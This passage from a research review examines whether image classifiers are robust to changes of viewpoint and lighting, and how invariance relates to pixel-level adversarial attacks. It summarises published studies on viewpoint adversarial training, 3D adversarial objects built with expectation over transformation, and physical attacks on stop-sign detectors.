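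The gains were much smaller on most other test sets. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0% on ImageNet-V, and from 57.4% to 65.9% on MIRO, a set of objects photographed from many angles. On five other sets it rose by 1.5 percentage points or less. On one of these, ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. VIAT trains on clean renderings of synthetic objects, and the other sets contain many difficulties besides viewpoint.

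Ruan and colleagues showed that training with VIAT can give networks much of the viewpoint robustness they lack, but did not report whether it also made the networks any harder to fool with small pixel changes.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, a longer version of the study, added a way to certify that small changes of viewpoint cannot alter an answer. For each object, the program starts from a natural view, shifts the camera at random 1,000 times, and takes the most common label. If that label has probability q, the majority answer stays the same for any change of viewpoint up to

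σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the typical size of the random shifts and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and q = 0.85, the limit is about 0.104. On the scale used, 0.1 is a turn of 3, 7 or 18 degrees, depending on the axis. VIAT raised the average limit for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150, and for ViT-B/16 from 0.167 to 0.201.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates q from samples. The vote also requires rendering the object from many nearby viewpoints, which a classifier with only one photograph can't do. The figures are therefore best read as measuring how stable each network is near an ordinary view.

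### Vision-language models

The longer study also tested models that learn from images paired with text. CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best. The test set, ImageNet-V+, has about 100,000 images of the same 1,000 synthetic objects, from views that the search found by attacking ViT-B/16. Among the models without VIAT that had trained only on ImageNet, the best scored 29.4%. The vision-language models had no special training on viewpoint either:

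| Model and image encoder | Photographs | Varied views of the 3D objects | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 76.9% | 66.6% | 38.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L/14 | 73.9% | 76.4% | 50.1% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4% | 83.8% | 57.9% |

The last two columns are the most useful comparison because they show the same objects from different views. The largest model, BLIP-2 with ViT-G/14, did better on varied views of the synthetic objects than on photographs, so changing the viewpoint did not hurt it much on average. It still lost about 26 points on the views chosen to cause errors. The search for those views targeted a different network, so a search aimed at BLIP-2 could probably cause a larger drop.

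Networks trained with VIAT scored higher on this test, with ViT-B/16 reaching 75.5% and Swin-B, another transformer, reaching 79.3%. But nine-tenths of the 1,000 objects had been in their training set, so these scores mostly measure recognition of familiar objects and aren't comparable with those in the table.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Larger versions of CLIP and BLIP-2 did better than smaller ones, so 2026 models may well do better still, but these results can't show by how much.

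### How much invariance is missing?

Some of the errors may occur because the image doesn't show enough to identify the object. A bus seen end-on from below, for example, may be unrecognisable. Alcorn and colleagues call assigning an arbitrary pose to a class an ill-posed task. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range so that people could recognise the objects, and describe the resulting images as easy for people. But they did not measure how accurate people were, so it isn't clear how close to 100% accuracy a network should get.

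Deep networks lack viewpoint invariance in the sense that nothing guarantees they will give the same answer from every recognisable view. All the ordinary networks in these tests made errors from some views, and VIAT reduced the number of errors without eliminating them. An alignment program has no such guarantee either. The stronger claim that networks usually fail when the viewpoint is new is fairly accurate for Inception-v3 in 2018, but not for the best vision-language models of 2023.

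The case is weaker for lighting. The main evidence comes from networks trained on plain, unpainted objects. In every one of these networks, the search found fewer errors by changing the light than by moving the camera, even though it changed the light by a larger share of its range.

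## Does more invariance make a network less vulnerable to small perturbations?

Six numbers specify the pose of a rigid object. About 27 more describe distant lighting, nine for each colour channel, because combinations of nine images can closely approximate how a matte object looks under different lighting. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Invariance to pose and lighting therefore makes a network insensitive to only about 33 of the 150,528 independent directions in which an attacker can change the image.

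Let t be the change in the image when one of the 33 numbers changes slightly, for example when the mug turns by a fraction of a degree. If the network's loss L does not respond to that turn, then

∇ₓL · t = 0

and the gradient that guides the attack has no component along t. Suppose an ordinary network's gradient points in a random direction, and we remove the parts of it that lie along all 33 directions. On average its squared length falls by 33/150,528, or 0.02%, and its length by about 0.01%. An l2 attack would have to be about one part in 9,000 larger to do the same damage.

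Invariance could matter more than this count suggests, for two reasons. First, the gradient may not be random. If most pixel attacks amounted to changes of pose and lighting, removing those directions would remove most of the attack. Second, a network that gives the same answer over whole orbits differs from an ordinary one everywhere, not just in 33 directions at one image, and that difference could make it more or less robust.

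### Imitating a pixel attack with physical changes

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, tested whether physical changes can reproduce a pixel attack. They put a renderer in front of a classifier so that they could compute gradients for surface normals, lighting and material as well as for pixels. The objects came from 55 categories of 3D model, and the classifiers were the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-34. They computed a pixel attack on each of 233 images, then searched for normals, lighting and material that would render the attacked image. The search made almost no progress. For AlexNet, only 8 of the refitted images kept the wrong label, and the vast majority regained the correct one.

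Limitations of the search may explain some of this failure. The program could adjust the surface normal separately at every pixel, which should let it reproduce many small changes in brightness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that there may be good physical approximations their methods could not find. They also point out that repainting the object point by point can always reproduce a pixel attack. But paint is part of the object, and changing the viewpoint or lighting does not alter it.

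They also attacked the physical quantities directly. In this table, the size of a change is the root-mean-square change per pixel in the successful attacks, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet fooled | Size | ResNet-34 fooled | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 0.006 | 99.6% | 0.005 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 0.011 | 88.4% | 0.009 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 0.026 | 14.2% | 0.029 |
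| Material | 18.9% | 0.026 | 3.4% | 0.055 |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4% | 0.018 | 94.9% | 0.016 |

The attack on normals worked nearly as well as the one on pixels, probably because it could also adjust separate numbers at every point. A change of lighting or material alters many pixels together. Lighting attacks succeeded much less often, and the successful ones changed the picture about five times as much as pixel attacks did. Pixel attacks were also the most successful against a network that answered questions about rendered scenes, working 96% of the time, compared with 49% for lighting attacks and 8% for material attacks.

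In a further experiment, the attacker could change only 14 numbers, which set the object's position, rotation and colour, and the lighting. These changes fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel attacks fooled them on 99 and 102. The low success rates seem to conflict with the earlier searches, which found bad views of most objects, but they are weak evidence about how many bad poses lie nearby. Zeng and colleagues penalised every change to the pixels, so their search favoured very small movements, and they started from images that the networks had classified with high confidence. They also relied on estimated gradients, which are a poor guide to bad poses. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps over rotations and shifts left a network with 63% accuracy, while trying every combination on a grid reduced it to 3%.

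The refitting result bears more directly on whether invariance reduces vulnerability. If it holds up with better optimisers, a network could ignore every small change of pose, lighting and material and still be vulnerable to the pixel attacks that Zeng and colleagues computed. They suggest refitting and re-rendering as a defence, but their pixel attacks did not account for that step, and an attacker who knew about it could try to evade it.

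### One white dot and one black dot

The earlier problem of one white dot and one black dot on a grey background shows most clearly how invariance affects the classifier as a whole. Requiring shift invariance cuts the best linear margin from 2 to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. The margin is then 0.071 for a 28 by 28 image and 0.009 for a 224 by 224 image.

In the dot example, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The white dot has the value 1 and everything else is 0, so as the dot moves around the image, the score equals each weight in turn. The black dot gives the same scores with a minus sign. To separate the two dots wherever they are, every weight has to be positive, and the margin is twice the smallest weight. To measure the margin as a distance, we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The smallest weight is then largest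 when all the weights equal 1/√d.

For images in general, only the mean brightness survives. Slide a picture through all d positions, and each weight meets each pixel value exactly once. The average score over all the shifts is therefore

(sum of the weights) × (sum of the pixels) / d

If two pictures have the same mean brightness, a linear classifier's average score over all shifts is the same for both, so no linear boundary can separate all the shifts of one from all the shifts of the other. For example, a shift-invariant linear classifier cannot tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones if both patterns are half black and half white.

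Singla and colleagues prove that some infinitely wide two-layer networks learn a linear rule here, even though they are not restricted to one. A convolutional network that averages its filter responses over all positions learns to judge the dots by total brightness. A fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, learns the boundary that has a margin of 2. Real networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. Fooling the fully connected ones took an l2 change of nearly 1, which erased the dot and left a plain grey image, while fooling the convolutional ones took a change of only about 1/√d.

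But a classifier can be shift invariant without being this fragile. One such rule adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and outputs the sign of the sum. The white dot gives 1 + 0 = 1 and the black dot gives 0 − 1 = −1, wherever they are. The smallest change that alters the answer for the white dot is to lower it to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5. This change has an l2 size of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, regardless of the image's size.

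No classifier that recognises both dots in every position can have a robustness above 0.71. A white dot in one place and a black dot in another are √2 apart, and the image halfway between them is 0.71 from each. Whatever label the classifier gives the halfway image, that label is wrong for at least one of the dots, so a change of 0.71 is enough to get that dot misclassified. Shift invariance by itself therefore lowers the best possible robustness from 1 to 0.71. The further drop to 0.036 in a 28-by-28 image comes from adding up all the pixels, which lets an attacker combine tiny changes to every pixel.

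### Digits and photographs

Singla and colleagues then varied the amount of shift invariance in networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had a single layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole 28-by-28 image. Without a border, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Adding a border that continues the image from its opposite edge lets the filters slide, and the network averages their responses over all positions. As the border grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of random shifts that left the label unchanged rose from 18% to 98%, with most of the rise coming after 16 pixels. More shift-invariant networks lost more accuracy under both l2 and l-infinity attacks.

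This is their best-controlled evidence from real images, because the networks had the same filters and differed only in the border. But a wider border also means averaging over more positions, and in the dot problem the averaging caused most of the loss of robustness. A network that became shift-invariant in some other way might have lost less. The digits are also centred, so the task doesn't need shift invariance. Singla and colleagues suggest that designers could gain robustness by giving up invariances that a task doesn't need.

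Their comparisons of larger networks also link greater shift invariance to greater vulnerability, but are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was more robust to attack. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a fully connected network gave the same label after a shift only 35% and 29% of the time, compared with over 75% for several ResNets. The ResNets were more accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell faster as the attacks grew.

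AlexNet is an old and fairly shallow design, so it differs from the others in many ways. Singla and colleagues checked one rival explanation, batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training. Other researchers had blamed it for adversarial examples, but VGG networks without it were still less robust than AlexNet.

Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 84% and 78%, also resisted pixel attacks better than two ResNets with 87% and 88%. The smallest of these gaps in consistency is under four points, and transformers and ResNets process images so differently that it is hard to attribute the difference in robustness to that gap. Transformers are not always more robust. In Madan and colleagues' tests, small camera movements fooled transformers more often than they fooled convolutional networks.

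All the attacks on digits and photographs in these comparisons used PGD with ten steps and one random start. This is a fairly weak attack, which can miss errors that a longer search would find. If it missed more errors in the fully connected networks than in the convolutional ones, the true difference in robustness is smaller than measured.

### When the invariant network was more robust

Singla and colleagues also built two artificial problems to find out why invariance might hurt. Every example was a list of 2,000 numbers. In one problem, the lists in each class were random and at right angles to each other. In the other, they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average l2 size of the change needed to fool each network:

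| Data and network | 50 examples per class | 100 examples per class | 200 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lists, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random lists, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Invariance made the network about three times less robust on the random lists, and two to three times more robust on the waves.

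The difference lies in what a shift does to the data. Shifting one random list through every position produces lists that together fill all 2,000 dimensions. A shifted wave is only a mixture of two waves that the class already contains:

sin(2πk(x + s)) = cos(2πks) · sin(2πkx) + sin(2πks) · cos(2πkx)

Requiring shift invariance on the waves therefore adds no new dimensions for the network to deal with.

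The waves also show that the linear theorem poorly predicts the robustness of some networks. Every wave has a mean of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes. The convolutional network must have learned a nonlinear rule, and that rule was more robust than the one the fully connected network learned.

A third problem, tested only on fully connected networks, separated the effect of dimension from that of margin. Each class had a shared component of strength p, which kept the classes at least √2·p apart however many examples they contained. With p = 0, going from 50 to 200 examples per class cut the average perturbation needed to change the network's classification from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170, so the extra dimensions hardly mattered when the classes were well separated. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude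 that invariance makes networks more vulnerable when the extra dimensions reduce the linear margin.

The distance between orbits cannot be the whole explanation. Nearly any two random lists of 2,000 numbers are close to perpendicular, so shifting them barely brings the classes closer together. A very robust shift-invariant classifier probably exists for the random lists as well as for the dots, but training did not find it.

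### Rotations against pixel changes

The evidence on rotation is similar. According to Singla and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues (2020) made networks more rotation-invariant by training on rotated images and by using group-equivariant convolutions, which apply each filter in several orientations. The networks became less robust to adversarial attack as their rotation invariance increased.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the reverse, whether making a network robust to pixel changes also makes it more invariant. On handwritten digits, training against l-infinity attacks lowered accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 26% to 1%. On CIFAR-10, it raised that accuracy only from 3% to 6%. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

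Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some problems a classifier cannot have both kinds of robustness. In their artificial problem, each image has a label of +1 or −1, one strong pixel and d weak ones. The strong pixel equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/α. Each weak pixel has an average of only α/√d times the label, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.

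When d = 10,000 and α = 2, the strong pixel averages 1 for the positive class with a noise of 0.5, and each weak pixel averages 0.02 with a noise of 1. Added together, the weak pixels are as informative as the strong one, because their sum averages 200 with a noise of 100. Either the strong pixel or this sum alone gives the right label about 98% of the time.

An l-infinity attack of size 0.04 can lower every weak pixel from an average of 0.02 to −0.02. This reverses the evidence from their sum but barely changes the strong pixel, so a classifier that reads only the strong pixel is safe from it. A small rotation or shift can hide the strong pixel by moving it to one of N places, where N is 49 if shifts of up to three pixels each way are possible. A classifier that ignores all those places is safe from the movement, but it depends on the weak pixels. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's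 error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, while always giving the same label has an error rate of 1/2.

Unlike the margin result for the dots, this one covers nonlinear classifiers. The brightest-plus-darkest rule works on the dots because a dot stands out from a plain background. In Tramèr and Boneh's problem, the noise in the surrounding pixels is as large as the strong pixel, so a classifier can't find that pixel once it has moved. Photographs have much more structure to help locate an object. Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple data don't necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

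They also trained real networks against each kind of attack. The pixel attacks had a limit of 0.3 on handwritten digits and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and the spatial attacks tried rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Accuracy under attack was:

| Trained on | Digits, pixel attack | Digits, spatial attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
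| Ordinary images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Pixel attacks | 91% | 0% | 71% | 9% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | 95% | 0% | 83% |

The bottom row is the most direct evidence on this question. Spatial training gave the networks most of the spatial invariance they had lacked, but a pixel attack still fooled them every time, so supplying this invariance did not remove the vulnerability. The ordinary networks already had zero accuracy under this attack, so the experiment cannot show whether spatial training made them slightly better or worse against weaker pixel attacks.

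One network can be robust to both rotations and shifts and small pixel changes, with some loss of accuracy. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image gave 84% accuracy on digits and 66% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could pick either kind. Accuracy fell to 63% and 56% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change.

### Equivariant networks that resisted attack

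Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They added group-equivariant layers, some for quarter turns and others for changes of scale, to convolutional networks and attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The most robust of the five designs ran an ordinary layer, a rotation-equivariant layer and a scale-equivariant layer side by side and passed on all their outputs. It beat the ordinary network at every attack strength without adversarial training. A ten-layer network made only of equivariant layers kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method and 65% under PGD, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

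That limit is about 2.5/255, well below the 4/255 that Tramèr and Boneh used on the same images. The benefit also depended on how the layers were connected. When Wang and colleagues put the rotation-equivariant layer before the ordinary ones instead of beside them, accuracy under larger attacks fell below 15% for the fast gradient sign method and almost to zero for PGD. The same happened when they kept the three parallel layers but combined their outputs with learned weights. If equivariance itself gave the protection, these networks should have had some too.

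Results on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images were also mixed. With attacks of size 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy, and the network with an added rotation branch averaged 13.6%. The network with rotation and scale branches, which had been the best on clean images, averaged 3.0%.

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, but it supports less than they claim. They prove that in a rotation-equivariant network, the gradient has the same length at every rotated version of an image. All the versions are therefore equally robust, but not necessarily more robust than they would be in an ordinary network. They also prove that the gradient varies less along an orbit than away from it, and they acknowledge that the network remains susceptible to changes that leave the orbit. By the dimension count, nearly every direction leaves the orbit. Quarter turns make the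 problem worse because they produce only four versions of an image, with no small steps between them, so these rotations add no directions along the orbit.

How robust a network seems also depends on the attacks used to test it. In gradient masking, a network resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients have become useless, even though small perturbations can still cause errors. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case in networks that classify handwritten digits. Training against l-infinity attacks taught the first layer to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so l1 and l2 attacks that follow the gradient miss changes that would work, such as making a few pixels much brighter. A network trained against all three types of attack seemed robust to gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% when tested with gradient-free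 attacks as well.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed around the particular defence. Neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD is adaptive in this sense. There is no obvious sign of masking in Wang and colleagues' results, since the stronger attack did more damage, as it should. But a gain measured only with these two attacks is provisional. The three sets of results compare as follows:

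| Study | Source of invariance | Images | Pixel attacks | Effect on pixel robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Architecture (shifts) | Digits, clothing, house numbers, photographs | PGD with 10 steps and one start | Usually lower |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Training (rotations and shifts) | Digits, CIFAR-10 | PGD with 100 steps and 20 to 40 starts, plus attacks without gradients | At zero with or without it |
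| Wang and colleagues | Architecture (quarter turns and scale) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Fast gradient sign method, PGD | Higher in some designs, low in others |

The tests with the strongest attacks gave the least support for the idea that more invariance makes a network less vulnerable to small perturbations. But the studies also used different networks and transformations, so attack strength may not be the reason their results disagree.

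Other work has achieved much more invariance but doesn't settle how this affects robustness to small pixel changes. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) rotate each picture before classifying it, so that its average brightness gradient points upwards. The network then receives nearly the same input for every rotated copy of a picture. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the worst rotation from 1.3% to 68.6%, but accuracy on upright images fell from 94% to 88%. The rotation step might also give a pixel attacker a new target. If the gradients in a picture almost cancel out, a tiny change can greatly alter the direction of their average and so turn the picture by a large angle. Åström found similar jumps when programs transform outlines into a standard view.

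In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) penalised ordinary networks during training whenever their output changed under a difficult rotation or shift. These networks got better results than specially designed equivariant ones. They also proved that, with unlimited data, spatial robustness need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as long as the transformations never change the correct label. Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off is therefore specific to pixel robustness and is not a general consequence of invariance.

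Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, trained a shift-invariant transformer that scored 71.1% on ImageNet both with and without random shifts that wrap round the image. The shifts lowered an ordinary version's score from 70.5% to 68.8%. Michaeli and colleagues mention adversarial robustness as a benefit of such consistency, but these scores measure only the response to shifts.

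### From flat images to viewpoint and lighting

An invariant classifier's margin can be no larger than the smallest distance between the orbits of two classes. Invariance therefore reduces the best possible margin when the transformations bring the classes closer together, as with the dots. When they don't, as with the waves, a network can be both invariant and more robust. Training may still produce a much smaller margin than the orbits allow, especially if the transformed examples fill many new dimensions or the network averages over the whole image.

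Nearly all these experiments shifted, rotated or rescaled flat pictures, and changes in viewpoint and lighting may behave differently. Lighting changes seem more like the waves. The images of a matte convex object stay close to a nine-dimensional subspace however many lights there are, so invariance to lighting should add few dimensions, unless the scene becomes so dark that all objects look alike. Viewpoint changes seem more like the moving dots, because they move edges and markings across the image. They can also make the orbits of two objects meet. A mug with its handle hidden can look exactly like a beaker, and near that view no classifier can have any margin between the two.

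These are inferences from simpler cases, and the viewpoint experiments described earlier do not test them. Adversarially trained networks did poorly on ImageNet-V, but that result concerns the reverse effect, whether resisting small perturbations makes a network more invariant to viewpoint. Ruan and colleagues did not report pixel attacks on the networks they had trained with VIAT. A direct test would be to run PGD with many restarts, along with some attacks that don't use gradients, on those networks and on matching ones trained without the worst views.

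## Can one altered object fool a network from every viewpoint?

An attacker who alters a real object has less control than one who edits the pixels of a single picture, because a camera may photograph the object from any position. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether this limitation makes adversarial examples harmless in practice. Within months, some of them had made objects that networks mislabelled from most viewpoints, though these usually needed larger alterations than a single picture does.

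### The case for not worrying

*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (labsix, 2017) gives a typical example of a fragile attack. Inception-v3 classified a slightly altered picture of a tabby cat as "guacamole", but recognised the cat again after a small rotation.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that self-driving cars therefore face little danger, since a car's camera sees each road sign from many distances and angles. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as label them. They printed 100 photographs of stop signs on ordinary paper, with and without alterations, and photographed the prints from two distances. YOLO detected these shares of the signs:

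| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

The alterations were large, with the fast gradient sign method changing each pixel by up to 51 levels out of 255. Still, none of the attacks disrupted detection much at 1.5 metres, but YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections to disrupt.

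Distance doesn't always weaken an attack. When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with the fast gradient sign method, recognition fell from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They suggest that the attack's pattern was coarser and so easier for the camera to record from further away.

Lu and colleagues also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely made mistakes. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames, which a majority vote over recent frames would have overruled. They tested changes of angle only briefly, and all their attacks were designed for a single picture. They left open whether someone could design an alteration that works from most views.

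### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let x be the pattern on an object's surface and x′ the altered pattern. Let t stand for a random pose, background and brightness, so that t(x′) is a picture of the altered object. The attacker chooses a wrong label y and solves

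maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability the network assigns to y, d is the difference in colour between the altered and original objects as they appear in the picture, and λ is the weight given to that difference.

At each step, the program draws 40 random poses and computes how changing each surface point would affect the score in each pose. This is easy because, once the pose is fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface points plus a constant. The program then averages these gradients across the poses and adjusts the surface slightly. If a change raises the probability of y in some poses and lowers it in others, its effects mostly cancel in the average, while changes that help in most poses build up. Because the program keeps drawing new poses, the result also tends to work in poses it never tried.

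The earlier linear example shows why this works and how much larger the changes must be. Suppose that in each view, the score for the wrong label is a weighted sum of 150,000 surface values, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing every value by 0.007 in the best direction for one view raises that view's score by 10.5. In a second view with unrelated weights, the effects of these changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.03. If the attacker instead chooses changes of 0.007 that most raise the average score across 100 unrelated views, the score rises by about 1.05 in every one of them. Raising it by 10.5 in all 100 requires changes ten times as large. In general, N unrelated views require changes about √N times as large (if the weights follow a bell curve), but similar views require smaller changes.

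Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, with full access to its gradients and with wrong labels chosen at random:

| What they tested | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects, 100 random poses each | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
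| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The chosen label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The network always recognised unaltered prints of both objects. labsix had announced that the network labelled the altered turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", but it did so in only 82% of the photographs. In the rest it was usually still wrong, most often answering "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle".

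These results address the objection about angle better than the one about distance. The simulated objects could turn in any direction, but the furthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car whose camera first detects a sign at 50 metres and which passes it at 5 metres covers a tenfold range. The program simulated lighting changes by making the picture brighter or darker and shifting its colours, but it did not model a lamp moving round the object. However, the printed turtle still fooled the network in photographs taken under very different lighting.

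### One answer for the whole orbit

A classifier that is perfectly invariant to viewpoint gives every view of an object the same label, but that label can be wrong. If someone paints a mug so that the classifier labels one view of it "teapot", the classifier must label every other view of the painted mug "teapot" as well.

The classifier that adds up all the pixels shows this. Once a tiny change to every pixel has made it mislabel the white dot, sliding the altered picture along doesn't change the sum, so the classifier stays wrong in every position. Likewise, a network invariant to rotation would still have labelled the rotated cat "guacamole". The protection that Lu and colleagues found must therefore have come partly from the networks' lack of invariance and partly from the camera's failure to record fine detail.

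In the linear example, a network that responded to the surface the same way from every view would have the same weights in all 100 views, so an attack on one view would work in all of them without being larger. This suggests that single-view attacks should transfer to other views more easily in networks trained with VIAT (adversarial training on viewpoints) than in ordinary networks.

The argument may not hold when part of the object is hidden. If the paint is only on the front of the mug, the mug looks ordinary from behind. A classifier that gets ordinary mugs right will label the back view "mug", and if it is also invariant on the painted mug, it must label the front "mug" too, so the paint would not fool it. But Moses and Ullman proved that no useful classifier can be invariant on every possible object, so it may not be invariant on the painted one. An attacker can also paint the whole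 surface, as Athalye and colleagues did.

If someone may have altered the object, agreement between views is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Voting can even help the attacker. If each photograph of the turtle independently has an 82% chance of being labelled "rifle", then "rifle" wins a majority of five photographs about 96% of the time. Lu and colleagues' majority vote works against errors that come and go as the camera moves, but EOT is designed to produce errors that persist across viewpoints.

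### What the extra views cost

Real networks are far from perfectly invariant, so each new view further constrains the attacker. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration. The average colour change per pixel was about 100 times as large for their simulated 3D objects as for their flat pictures, although the two tests also used different objects and backgrounds.

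In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, tested signs that another group had made to fool a classifier. Standard detectors still recognised the signs. The classifier had received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector also has to find the sign in the picture.

Two months later, three of the four researchers reported that they had fooled detectors after all. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) averaged gradients over video frames taken from different positions, much as EOT averages over simulated poses. On pictures of one person's face, a small alteration hid the face from a face detector in all 60 frames used to design the alteration, but in only 4 of 20 test frames. A large alteration hid the face in 19 of the 20 test frames.

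For stop signs, they made three patterns, pasted them digitally into new videos, and also printed them and drove past. The detector was Faster R-CNN:

| Pattern | Detected when pasted into test videos | Detected when printed | Ordinary sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 25 frames | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 1 of 25 frames | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
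| Third, most extreme | 0 of 12 frames | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the third clearly worked in print. The comparison may understate the printed patterns' effect, because the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to detect. Detection also varied greatly with conditions. Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of the third pattern in 1 of 35 frames against trees, but a dark print in 43 of 67 frames against the sky.

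The larger alterations were also harder to remove. Halving the resolution of each picture and then restoring its size defeated the attacks on single pictures, and the detector found the sign in all ten, but it hardly helped against the patterns designed for many views. Lu and colleagues suspect that tiny alterations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which are easy to disturb, while large ones form a pattern the network recognises.

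They had little success with alterations confined to a small part of the sign, but later attacks worked better. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports outdoor tests in which a printed poster over the sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames, and stickers fooled it in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, for which it had not been designed, in 40.2% of outdoor frames. Combining frames makes an attack harder, but according to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), carefully made examples can still deceive systems that track objects from one frame to the next. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe adversarial examples as a huge risk for automated driving.

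### Altering the shape

An attacker can also change the object's shape instead of its paint. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) did this with plain 3D models of objects such as aeroplanes and bicycles, each made of many small triangles. Moving a corner of a triangle tilts it, which changes how brightly it is lit. Where light strikes a matte surface at 45 degrees, for example, a tilt of 0.02 radians (just over one degree) changes the brightness by about 2%. If a triangle is 5 millimetres high, moving one corner by a tenth of a millimetre tilts it that much. The program follows the classifier's gradient back through the renderer to work out how to move the corners, and a penalty keeps neighbouring corners moving together so that the surface stays smooth.

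With viewpoint and lighting fixed, this produced the attacker's chosen wrong label almost every time, on both Inception-v3 and DenseNet, another convolutional network. People who saw an altered object for two seconds chose its true class over the attacker's label in 99.3% of 3,820 trials.

Xiao and colleagues then designed shapes using 5, 10 or 15 views and tested each on 20 new views from the same range of angles. These are the rates at which the network gave the chosen wrong label:

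| Views used in the design | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

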